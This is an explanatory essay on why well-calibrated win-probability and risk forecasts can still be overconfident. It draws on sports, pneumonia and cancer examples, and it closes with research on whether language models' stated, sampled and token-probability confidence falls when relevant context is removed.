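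A model can be calibrated over all games but overconfident over the games in which people use it. Suppose a coach worries when the opponents are in range and always consults the model then, but consults it in only a tenth of the other games. Out of 10,000 games, he consults it in 1,450, and the opponents are in range in 500 of those. His team wins 78.7% of the 1,450 games, but the model gives a 96.05% chance of winning every time. The coach's decision to consult the model is evidence that the lead is in danger, but that evidence is not among the model's inputs.

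Betting can make this selection even stronger. If a bookmaker sets odds with the blind model, people watching the game will bet on the trailing team at those odds only when it is in range. The leaders would win 40% of the games that drew these bets.

Dawid (1982) proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to be calibrated on any long series of test cases, as long as whoever picks the cases uses only what the forecaster knew at the time. Picking every Tuesday or every day after rain meets this condition. Picking games by the opponents' position breaks it if the model does not know the position. Picking games by their result breaks it for any forecaster, so even perfect forecasts would look overconfident on a collection of famous upsets.

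Selection can also affect the training data. If a database included every game with the opponents out of range but only a fifth of the games with them in range, a model trained on it would output 98.4% instead of 96.05%. nfl4th's old field goal model had this kind of selection problem because teams tend to try very long kicks only when they trust their kicker.

### The forecast changes what it could not see

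People act on forecasts, and their actions can change the hidden variable. Suppose leading teams used to defend hard in the last 30 seconds, so opponents reached field-goal range only 5% of the time. Coaches then see a forecast of 96%, decide the game is safe and rest their best defenders. If opponents now reach that range 30% of the time, the leaders' win rate falls to 81.3%. The arithmetic is the same as when the mix of games changes, except that the forecast itself caused this change.

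*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical case of this from the mid-1990s. A research project was trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

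The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. One of the project's datasets described 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, using 46 variables. These included age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment each patient later received.

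Caruana and colleagues do not give death rates for asthma patients, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 95% of asthma patients receive intensive care, and 5% die with it and 25% without it. The death rate in the records will be 6%, and a model that forecasts a 94% chance of survival will be calibrated. If hospitals use that forecast to send asthma patients home, only 75% will survive.

This harmed no patients, because the researchers noticed the rule before any trial. They reasoned that their most accurate models, neural networks, must have learned it too. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they couldn't know what similar errors remained, so they chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but easier to inspect. In one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk and logistic regression scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

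Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but had not confirmed it. An expert can delete or reverse such an effect in a readable model. That removes a dangerous recommendation but does not supply the missing treatment data, so the corrected risk is partly the expert's guess.

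A forecast that changes treatment can also appear to confirm itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves the therapy for patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it best. More of them die, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before.

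This is harmful, but it makes the forecast underconfident. If the model gave the untreated patients a 30% chance of survival and only 15% now survive, its forecast was not extreme enough. The asthma forecast would be overconfident, because people would respond to a prediction of safety by withdrawing the care that made patients safe. Feedback causes overconfidence when people respond to a forecast in a way that makes the predicted outcome less likely.

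A forecast can look too high because it was useful, as when a model warns that a patient will probably have a heart attack and the doctor prevents it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when doctors use a model calibrated on past patients to decide whom to treat, it stays calibrated only if each group's treatment stays the same or the change doesn't affect that group's outcomes. A model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has therefore not improved any group's treatment.

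Their proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one two-valued patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and comparing outcomes for their patients with outcomes for other doctors' patients.

Feedback can also remove the evidence that would expose an error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that withholds ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, some of these patients might do much better with it than the model predicts. The hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

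### Does an event have one true probability?

The 40% chance when the opponents are in range is itself an average over strong and weak kickers, calm and windy days, and kicks of different lengths. Calling the 96.05% forecast "56 points wrong" treats that average as the true chance. With enough detail about the ball, the air and the kicker's foot, the chance might be 0% or 100%.

Dawid concludes in *On Individual Risk* that the probability of a single event is relative to the information used to assess it, and he denies that objective individual risks exist. He considers whether estimates would settle on a "deep" risk as one added more facts about a person, but finds little evidence that they would. Such evidence would be hard to get because the group of people who match on every fact soon shrinks to one. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many groups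 with different rates, and the data don't determine which group to use.

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes the practical result in medicine, where valid models that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. It argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. The wins in the football example can also be distributed in more than one way. A forecaster could give all 10,000 leading teams 96.05%, or give 9,500 of them 99% and the rest 40%, or give the 9,605 eventual winners 100% and the rest 0%. All three sets of forecasts are calibrated and add up to 9,605 wins.

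*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) goes further and makes probability relative to a method as well as to information. Two insurers may describe a man in the same way but use different mortality tables, and so give him different chances of reaching 61. Dawid partly answers this by showing that two forecasters who use the same information, and whose forecasts remain calibrated on every selection that this information allows, must agree in the long run. But the result holds only in the limit and doesn't fix the probability of any particular event, so Höltgen's insurers can still disagree about one man.

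Some forecasts are still better than others. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) compares a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided at the start, at random, which days would be wet. We couldn't tell the two apart from records of rain. But if someone predicted new days more accurately, anyone who believed the chance was 50% would have to give up that belief.

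Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure for settling disputes. When two models often disagree by a lot, it finds a large group of cases in which one model's forecasts are consistently higher, compares both models with the actual results, and corrects whichever is further off. In the football example, it would select the games where the informed model forecasts 40%, find that the leaders won about 40% of them, and correct the blind model. Repeating this brings the two models into near agreement on almost every case, but they can still be wrong, since two models that both lack the opponents' position could agree on 96.05% indefinitely.

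"Wrong" can therefore mean that a forecast does worse than one based on better information. People can test this without settling whether true probabilities exist. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available and not worrying about unobservable risks when it isn't. He adds that forecasts based on more detail are harder to get right, so a forecaster may sensibly stop at a few simple facts. Field position is easy to include because the coach can see where the ball is. If it is in range, he should use 40%, and adjust that figure if he also knows who is kicking.

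## How can a missing variable be told from bad luck or a badly fitted model?

When a 99% forecast fails, a missing variable is only one possible explanation. The favourite may have been unlucky, or the model may have had the facts it needed but combined them wrongly, or it may have been trained on too few games. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the favourite was just unlucky, adding an input will make the model more complicated without improving it.

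### Two famous collapses

Atlanta led New England 28–3 in the third quarter of the February 2017 Super Bowl, the NFL championship game, but lost in overtime. Inpredictable's *Judging Win Probability Models* (2018) gives ESPN's estimate of Atlanta's chances of winning as 99.7%, and Chase (2017) reports that estimates from different models ranged from 99.5% to 99.9% late in that quarter.

The simplest check is to count how similar past cases turned out, which requires no model. Hot Air's *The Super Bowl wasn't really like the election* (2017) quotes a count by FiveThirtyEight of 364 earlier games, all since 1999, in which a team trailed by 24 to 27 points at some point in the third quarter. The trailing team won three of them, or 0.8%. With so few comebacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. The record supports a forecast in the high nineties for the leading team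 but is too small to distinguish 99.7% from 98.5%.

In *Is win probability broken?*, Carleton suggests that team strength is a missing variable. Teams that fall 25 points behind are usually bad, so their record may be a poor guide to the chances of a team good enough to reach the Super Bowl. Under Pro Football Reference's formula, a team that trails an equal opponent by 25 points with 20 minutes left has a 0.06% chance of winning. The chance is 0.18% if the trailing team is seven points better than its opponent, and 0.02% if it is seven points worse. Team strength can therefore change the odds of a comeback about eightfold while moving the leader's forecast by only about 0.15 percentage points, which is too small a difference to detect from one game.

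A similar collapse happened in game 4 of the 2026 NBA basketball finals. The San Antonio Spurs led the New York Knicks by 20 points with 9:33 left, and ESPN gave the Spurs a 99.6% chance of winning, but the Knicks won 107–106. Kram (2026), in *NBA Finals Game 4*, mentions several things that might have made the lead less safe than it looked. The Spurs' star, Wembanyama, rested for only 58 seconds of the second half and may have been tired, and another starter, Castle, was in foul trouble.

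Tiredness could be a missing variable, but anyone can list possible missing variables after a defeat. The Spurs also made only eight of their 39 shots after halftime. Kram thinks this was partly bad luck, and that they had been about as lucky in the first half as they were unlucky in the second. To find out whether tiredness matters, an analyst would have to define it in advance and look at every game in which a team with a tired star had a large lead.

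### How often should a losing team reach 99%?

Analysts can calculate how many collapses luck alone should produce. They use the martingale property, which means that a rational forecast's expected next value equals its current value. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of winning, and the next play will either raise it to 90% or cut it to 60%. The rise must be twice as likely as the fall, because ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60% = 80%. If the rise were more likely than that, the forecast should already be above 80%. Such a forecast can swing widely, but nobody with the same information can predict which way it will move on average.

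Now take a game between equal teams, with a forecast that moves continuously, and follow Team A until its forecast first reaches 99% or the game ends. If the forecast never reaches 99%, Team A must have lost, because a winner's forecast passes 99% on its way to 100%. The forecast at the stopping point is therefore either 99% or 0%, and by the martingale property it must average 50%:

0.50 = P(A reaches 99%) × 0.99 + P(A never reaches 99%) × 0

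Team A therefore reaches 99% in 0.50/0.99 = 50.5% of games. It wins 50% of all games, so in the remaining 0.5% it reaches 99% and loses. The same goes for Team B, which means that a losing team reaches 99% in about 1% of games. For any other level p, the share is:

2 × (0.5/p − 0.5) = (1 − p)/p

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) prove in *The Blown Lead Paradox* that the same result holds for unequal teams, as long as the favourite's starting win probability is no higher than p.

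| Loser's peak reaches | Share of games | Games per NBA regular season (1,230) | Games per NFL regular season (272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33.3% | 410 | 91 |
| 90% | 11.1% | 137 | 30 |
| 95% | 5.3% | 65 | 14 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 12 | 2.7 |
| 99.6% | 0.4% | 4.9 | 1.1 |

A collapse like the Spurs' has a 1-in-250 chance of happening in any one game, but even a perfectly calibrated model could produce about five of them in an NBA season. Smaller reversals are common. By the formula, half of all losers should have reached a win probability of at least 67% at some point. *A Paradox of Blown Leads* (Pipping and Wyner, 2025) found the same proportion in nflfastR's estimates for 645 NFL games between closely matched teams.

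After the finals, Gelman (2026) simulated the problem in *The New York Knicks and the martingale property of calibrated probability forecasts*. He treated the score difference as a random walk between equal teams, which gives an exact win probability at every moment. With ten updates a minute, the eventual loser had a win probability above 99% at some point in 61 of 10,000 games, or 0.6%. With 100,000 games the share was 0.72%, and with 50 updates a minute it rose to 0.84%. Gelman guessed that continuous updating would give 0.85%.

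The exact figure is 1.01%, and the difference comes from jumps between updates. A forecast may jump from 98.7% to 99.4%, and a team at 99.4% loses less often than one at 99%. If the first reading above 99% averages 99.4%, the expected share is 0.6/99.4, or 0.6%. Some winners also jump from below 99% to victory on the final update, which lowers the share further. Real forecasts also move in jumps, so (1 − p)/p is an upper limit for them.

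Gelman had expected a figure above 1% because he was picking the most extreme moment of each game, and he notes that calibration need not hold for forecasts picked this way. Nobody can know that a forecast has peaked until the game is over. A peak below 100% always belongs to a team that lost, so every forecast in a collection of such peaks will have failed, however good the model. In the 2023 Super Bowl, for example, Philadelphia's chances peaked at 78.4% before it lost. A losing team should get that high in up to 27.6% of games, rather than the 21.6% found by subtracting the peak from 100%.

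Testing a team's estimate when it first passes 99% is fairer, because this meets Dawid's condition that cases be chosen using only information available at the time.

### How reliable are ESPN's extreme forecasts?

ESPN publishes its forecasts but not its full method, so outsiders can check the forecasts against game results without knowing all the inputs. Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020) checked 1,213 NBA games in *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*. In 555 games, ESPN gave the home team a chance above 99.5% at some point, and the home team won 553 of them. In 343 games, ESPN gave the home team a chance below 0.5%, and the home team won one. Favourites lost three times in 898, or 0.33%, which is consistent with the forecasts. But a true loss rate of almost 1% could also have produced only three losses.

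Yeh and colleagues also compared ESPN's forecasts with those of a logistic regression that used only the score difference and ESPN's pregame forecast. ESPN's forecasts were not significantly better. ESPN's model apparently also uses information such as possession and fouls, so either this information adds little in basketball or the model uses it poorly.

Kaye (2023) expected to find overconfidence in ESPN's college football forecasts. In *Exploring the Tail Behavior of ESPN's Win Probability Model*, he looked at games with more than about five minutes left and a lead of no more than 24 points. Teams given less than a 2% chance won 1.02% of 3,613 cases, with a 95% interval from 0.72% to 1.36%. Kaye concluded that the model was doing well, but the test is lenient because forecasts below 2% include some of 0.1%, and he does not give their average. If they averaged 0.5%, the underdogs won about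 twice as often as predicted.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran the most demanding check, on 1,848 NFL games and 8,276 NBA games from the 2018 to 2024 seasons. They recorded the forecast when each team's win probability first passed a given level, then compared it with how often those teams lost.

| League | Level passed | Number of cases | Implied losses | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 95% | 8,663 | 4.2% | 6.5% |
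| NBA | 99% | 7,660 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| NFL | 95% | 1,842 | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| NFL | 99% | 1,705 | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Chance could easily explain the gap at 95% in the NFL, but not the other three gaps. At 99%, NFL favourites lost about 27 times, when the forecasts implied about nine losses. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner treat this as a local result because the NFL forecasts passed their test of losers' peaks over the whole range (p = 0.74). The NBA forecasts clearly failed that test. At most 5% of games should fall in the formula's most extreme 5% of collapses, but 6.3% of NBA games did.

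This does not contradict Yeh and colleagues, who mostly tested forecasts at fixed points in the game. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran a similar test and also found few problems, nearly all of them late in games. At a first crossing, the forecast has just risen. If ESPN's model overreacts to a run of baskets, its forecasts will tend to be too high then, even if the errors largely cancel out at any fixed time. Nobody has tested this explanation. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner say that the NBA excess could come from the model's form, its information, changes in the league or the way ESPN publishes its numbers. The best evidence of overconfidence in ESPN's forecasts therefore doesn't show that a variable is missing.

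Some evidence suggests that 2020 was an unusual NFL season. The Ringer counted eight failed 98% forecasts by Week 8. If the season was not picked for its collapses, a calibrated model would produce that many less than 1% of the time. In Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's data, leaving out 2020 lowers the NFL's share of extreme collapses from 4.5% to 4.0%, more than leaving out any other season. This implies that roughly 7% or 8% of games in 2020 were in the extreme 5%.

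An older claim of overconfidence is harder to assess. In The Ringer's *The Real Super Bowl Loser?*, the computer scientist Konstantinos Pelechrinis says he found 50 games from the 2016 season in which Pro Football Reference gave a team a 98% chance of winning, and that those teams won only 80% of them. The article does not explain how he chose the 50, and they were probably not all the games with a 98% favourite. In ESPN's data, about nine NFL games in ten have a 99% favourite before the end, which would be over 240 games a season. Ten losses in 50 games would be strong evidence against the model if the 50 included every game with a 98% favourite. But if he found all ten losses by searching the whole season of 267 games, a calibrated model could have produced them up to about 5% of the time.

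### The right facts, wrongly combined

A model can also be overconfident because its structure is wrong. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports a clear case in cricket. In Twenty20 cricket, each side bats once, until it has faced 120 balls or lost ten wickets (ten batters are out). The side batting second chases a known total. Its position at any moment consists of the balls left, the wickets left and the runs it still needs.

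Mishra's data covered 1,162 chases and 130,029 balls in the Indian Premier League. His model estimates the probability of each possible result of the next ball, from no runs to six or the loss of a wicket, then works backward from the end of the chase to calculate the chance of winning. Brill and colleagues used the same calculation for their toy version of football. Mishra's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. When sides needed 10 to 12 runs per over (six balls), the model gave them an 18% chance on average, but they won 29% of the time. In the easiest chases it gave them 97.7%, and they won 96.3%.

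The model assumes that once the position is known, the result of one ball carries no information about the next. To see how this can go wrong, suppose a side has two balls left. The batter has a 60% chance of hitting each ball for four runs on half of all pitches and a 20% chance on the other half, so the average is 40%.

- A side that needs a four from both balls succeeds in (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 20% of games. A model that uses 40% for each ball gives it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.
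- A side that needs a four from either ball succeeds in (0.84 + 0.36)/2 = 60% of games. The model gives it 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%.

This model omits the pitch, but so would a simple table of past results, which would still give the correct 20% and 60%. The error comes from averaging over pitches separately for each ball, although both balls share the same pitch. Hot and cold streaks in scoring would have the same effect.

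So it makes sense to try a freer model with the same inputs before looking for new ones. Mishra gave boosted trees the balls, wickets and runs, and trained them directly on results to estimate win probability. On 164 later matches, the trees' log loss was 0.094 nats lower than the exact model's, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.174. A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The gain means that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result rose from about 59% to 65%.

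The assumption about separate balls probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Scoring rose from 1.34 runs per ball in the training seasons to 1.60 in the test seasons. When Mishra gave recent seasons more weight in the exact model, the gap to the unchanged trees shrank to 0.037 nats. Much of the original gap therefore came from a change in the game that the exact model handled worse than the trees.

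Mishra then added the number of balls the batter had faced as an input, because cricket followers often say that a batter who has been in for a while is "set" and scores more easily. The trees' log loss changed by 0.0004 nats, with an interval from −0.0032 to 0.0035, so the variable was of practically no use. This result doesn't rule out the pitch, the weather or the quality of the players as missing variables, and Mishra accepts that some other variable might help.

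Adding an input can even make the estimates worse. Trees with a fuller set of inputs, including the total the side was chasing, had a log loss of 0.461, compared with 0.437 for the trees with three inputs. According to Mishra, this happened because the trees with more inputs had learned which totals were hard to reach in the older, lower-scoring seasons.

Other checks suggest that successive balls are linked. The exact model's probabilities for a single ball were within two percentage points of the real frequencies at every level of difficulty, so it was not badly wrong about single balls. But good and bad scoring tended to persist for three to five balls. To test whether shared conditions such as the pitch explained this, Mishra shuffled the balls within each innings (one side's turn to bat), which kept the conditions but destroyed the order. Only about 18% of the correlation between neighbouring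 balls remained, so most of it came from streaks.

Finally, Mishra simulated chases from blocks of consecutive real balls, which preserve streaks, instead of drawing every ball separately. With blocks of 20, the average gap between forecasts and results fell 26%, from 6.1 to 4.5 percentage points. The true effect of streaks is probably larger, because each new block interrupts one. Mishra concludes by elimination that links between balls also explain the rest of the gap. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the check on single balls averaged over many positions and could have missed errors in some of them. Unrecorded differences between players also create links between balls, so the same problem can be described as a wrong model structure or a missing variable.

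### Too few games to learn from

Even a flexible model with every relevant input will make errors if it has too little data. In Brill and colleagues' toy sport, only the time, the score and the position of the ball affect the result. Their boosted trees received all three, so any error had to come from the fitting.

Play-by-play records contain less information than their row counts suggest, because all the plays in a game share one result. A set of 4,101 simulated games with 56 plays each has almost 230,000 rows, but Brill and colleagues found that about 128,000 plays from separate games would train an equally accurate model. This effective sample size was 56% of the number of rows. It was 31% with half as many games and 84% with twice as many. The researchers expect the reduction to be larger in real football, which has far more possible states.

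The usual way of measuring uncertainty missed much of the resulting error. Brill and colleagues refitted the model to random resamples of the data and took the middle 90% of its estimates as the range. When they resampled single plays, the range contained the true win probability only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling the plays within each game raised it to 76%. To reach 90%, they had to shrink each resample to 35% of the original number of games, which produced the 6.3-point intervals described earlier. Nobody can make this adjustment for real games, because their true win probabilities are unknown.

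A gap of a few percentage points between forecasts and results is therefore weak evidence of a missing variable. The errors in the simulation were worst early in games, when large leads are rare. The study is less informative about forecasts near 0% or 100%, because Brill and colleagues automatically extended the interval to 0% for estimates below 2.5% and to 100% for estimates above 97.5%.

College football provides a real example of a rare position. According to *Revamping Win Probability for 2025*, College Football Data's old model gave a 36% chance of winning to a tied team that had the ball one yard from the opponent's goal line with one second left. A very short field goal would almost certainly have won the game. College Football Data doesn't list the old model's inputs, but nearly all football models include field position.

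The 36% forecast is itself a sign of bad fitting. A tied team with the ball and one second left can usually settle for overtime, where its chances are about even. If the model had lacked field position but averaged over it correctly, its forecast would have been 50% or slightly more. Missing field position can't explain 36% unless the model also rated the team much weaker than its opponent. College Football Data says the old model had no way to handle rare situations. It trained a separate model on the final minutes of close games and blended the two models.

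Modellers have to decide how far to pool a rare position with others like it, because too much pooling brings in games that were not really similar and too little makes the forecast depend on chance events in a few games. Inpredictable compared its NBA model with ESPN's when Houston had the ball and a three-point lead with 1:13 left. Inpredictable's model gave Houston a 95.5% chance of winning and ESPN's gave 83%. Inpredictable's author suspected that the right answer was in between. At least one of the models was therefore off by more than six percentage points, although their overall Brier scores were almost the same (0.162 for Inpredictable and 0.166 for ESPN).

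### Which test should come first?

Before looking for a missing variable, an analyst should check that there is an error to explain. The analyst should choose cases by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first time a team passes 99%, and count games instead of plays. If teams given a 99% chance of winning really win 98% of the time, an analyst needs about 800 such cases, or roughly three NFL seasons, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

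If the forecasts fail too often, the next step is to fit a more flexible model to the same inputs and compare it with the original on new games. If the new model does better, as in the cricket study, the original failed to use some of the information in its inputs. If the new model is just as overconfident in the same cases, the original model's structure is probably not the cause, and the analyst can start to suspect the inputs or a change in the game.

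The suspected variable should then be added to the freer model, since a rigid one may be unable to use it. The comparison of forecasts with and without the variable should focus on cases where it ought to matter. For example, the away team's timeouts, which nfl4th lacked, might hardly affect an average over all plays but should make a visible difference in close games with three minutes left. If adding them improves the forecasts there, they were a missing variable, but some other variable may still be missing if it doesn't.

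Collecting more data comes last because it takes longest, but the analyst can first estimate how much it would help by refitting the model to a quarter, a half and then all of the existing games. Errors that come from too little data should shrink as the number of games grows, while those caused by a missing variable will level off. In Brill and colleagues' simulation, doubling the number of games from 4,101 tripled the effective sample size. The NFL would need about 15 more seasons to add that many games, and its rules and style of play would change in the meantime. For rare positions at the end of a game, it may be better to write the rule into the program by hand, as nfl4th's old code did for teams that could run out the clock.

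## Do language models become less sure when context is removed?

Language models usually become less sure when relevant text is missing, but their confidence often falls much less than their accuracy. A win-probability model has a fixed list of inputs, so anyone who reads the list can see what is missing. A language model takes whatever text the user supplies and usually answers even when the deciding fact is missing, so researchers can delete that fact and compare the answers. The results depend partly on which of several possible numbers they use to measure the model's confidence.

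### Three measures of confidence

Stated confidence is the probability a model gives when asked how sure it is. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer and has it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers that match the most frequent one. If a model answers a question ten times and six of the answers are "Denver", its sampled confidence is 60%.

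The third measure is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the answer "B".

These measures can disagree because of how each is taken. Sampled confidence depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens with the probabilities it has calculated. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the likeliest one, so its answers should all agree even if that token had a probability of only 51%. At 0.7, a one-token answer with a probability of 70% and a single rival comes up in about 77% of samples. Token probability can make a firm answer look doubtful, because the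 model may divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "New York" and "NYC".

A language model's stated confidence seems to come from a separate judgement, not from the process that produces its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that changing a model's internal activity just before it answered had no detectable effect on its stated confidence, while the same changes just after the answer had a substantial effect. The paper interprets this to mean that the model rates how well the answer fits the question. If so, a plausible answer could get a high rating even when the text that would settle the question is missing.

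Different measures of a model's confidence can diverge widely. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave models medical multiple-choice questions without the correct option. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, but its average token probability for the option it chose was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from an even spread over four options. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that for 172 of 200 questions in one conversation test of Qwen2.5-7B, the likelihood of the model's answer rose but its stated confidence did not.

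*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence also varies with the format in which researchers ask for it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that the same partial reasoning gets a lower confidence score on average when the problem is presented alone than when it comes with additional context.

Most experiments use these measures to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, which is different from the chance that an event will happen. For example, a model could assign a 99% probability to "about 60%" being the right win probability for a team.

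### Cutting the passage short

van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model. He used SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are short phrases in an accompanying passage. For each of 400 questions, he gave the model the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or none. At each length the model answered ten times, in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7.

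The clearest results come from 148 questions that depended on the passage. Van Buuren included only questions for which all ten answers agreed and were correct when the model had the full text. When the text was removed, accuracy fell to 0.05 and sampled confidence to 0.52. The model became less sure, but its sampled confidence was still about ten times its accuracy. The low temperature probably accounts for some of this gap.

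Entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread, followed the loss of accuracy better:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of repeated answers that give answer k. Suppose five of ten answers agree, so sampled confidence is 0.5. Entropy is 0.69 if the other five share a second answer, and 1.50 if they all differ. Sampled confidence doesn't reflect this wider spread because it depends only on the share of the most frequent answer.

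With half of each passage available, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, modestly more than the 19% explained by sampled confidence. Entropy isn't a probability, so a user can't tell from a value of 1.50 alone how often such an answer is wrong.

Neither measure can detect an error that the model repeats every time. For 41 of the 400 questions, the model was always right with the passage and gave essentially the same wrong answer every time without it. One question was what "AFC" stands for. The passage was about the Super Bowl, so the correct answer was the American Football Conference. Without the passage, the model kept answering with the Asian Football Confederation. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the ten answers indicated that it was a guess. This resembles the shortcut of filling in the most likely value of a missing variable instead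 of averaging over the possible values.

Van Buuren's 148 questions include only those whose answers varied when the passage was missing. This choice favours entropy and makes the model look less overconfident. Adding back the 41 excluded questions, with a sampled confidence of about 1 and an accuracy of 0, would bring average confidence to roughly 0.62 and average accuracy to roughly 0.04.

For another 54 questions, the model gave the same correct answer with and without the passage. It had presumably learned these facts in training, so its confidence did not need to fall. Removing text should lower confidence only to the extent that it makes the model more likely to be wrong.

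The loss of a single sentence, as can happen when software shortens a long text, can be harder to notice than a larger loss. *SELD* (2026) studied such losses by deleting a key sentence from one copy of a text and a control sentence of equal length from another. In 63–78% of pairs, the model's answer did not change after either deletion. An unchanged answer did not show that the evidence had survived, and even when the answers to three versions of a text all agreed, only 15–29% were correct.

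The probability a model gave its answer was a poor indicator that a key sentence had been removed. In a test on 2,414 new questions, the researchers looked at pairs in which the answer hadn't changed. Deleting the key sentence lowered the answer's probability more than deleting the control in only 53.9% of cases, when chance would give 50%. A broader measure of how far the model's output probabilities shifted identified the key sentence in 70.3% of cases, and the paper's own method did so in 82.7%. The outputs therefore contained some information about the missing sentence.

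A model can also remain confident when it has no evidence. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests a text classifier, which chooses from fixed options and is not a chat model. On documents that contained only filler, its average confidence was 57%, and it gave the same answer to a three-way sentiment question 90.7% of the time. Two versions with further training averaged 67% and 83% confidence on such documents, close to their confidence on documents with evidence.

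### Adding evidence one piece at a time

Researchers can also test how models respond to missing information by starting with very little and adding more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using guessing games and quiz questions with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. In one game, the model had to name a city from hints given one at a time. Four of the hints were that the city was in Asia, inland, in the tropics and in the southeast of the continent. The right answer was Bogor in Indonesia, but many other cities fit these hints.

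Llama 3.1 8B was right 14.5% of the time over the whole city game. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 75 percentage points, which implies that it was usually close to 90% sure. Its confidence also did not grow as it received more hints. It scored −0.07 on a scale where 1 means that confidence rises at every step and 0 means no trend. It scored above 0.5 on the quiz questions, so its stated confidence could respond to evidence in some settings.

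Zhang and colleagues got a better signal by asking the model whether the information so far was enough to make its answer the only correct one, then reading the token probability of "yes". This measure scored 0.69 for its trend in the city game. It was also better at distinguishing real information from a longer conversation when they replaced a hint with an empty exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). But it was still off by 35 points on average, so it was much better at showing when the model had learned something than at giving a usable probability.

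The amount of evidence can also vary independently of its relevance. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models different parts of the evidence for the same problem. They tested Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and three smaller Qwen models. The prompt offered the model a choice between answering now and seeking more information. Their main measure was another token probability, the probability that the model would choose to answer.

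Some of their questions needed three paragraphs in sequence, each supplying a fact needed to use the next. Given only the first two, the model answered correctly just 6% of the time, but its confidence measure was 0.71. Confidence had risen with each added paragraph, so it seemed to track how much of the evidence was present rather than whether there was enough to answer the question.

A medical case shows the same problem. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage, but other conditions can also cause one, and only a biopsy settles the matter. Li and colleagues report these results for Qwen3.5-9B:

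| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

Before training, adding the X-ray and the biopsy raised the success rate by 80 points but confidence by only four. Li and colleagues had the model answer each version of a problem ten times, recorded the share of correct answers, and trained the confidence measure to match that share. After training, the model was still too confident when given only the history, but its confidence rose sharply when it received the decisive evidence. On the three-paragraph questions, training lowered the model's misplaced confidence from 0.71 to 0.16.

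This is the best evidence here that language models can learn to respond properly to missing information. Training reduced the Brier score by 20–60% across all models and datasets. When Li and colleagues trained a model only on complete evidence, it did worse on every measure, so the training needed to include incomplete cases. The tests used only 60 to 80 problems per dataset, and the researchers chose in advance what to withhold. They also measured each model's chance of answering correctly, which depends on the model's own knowledge as well as on the evidence.

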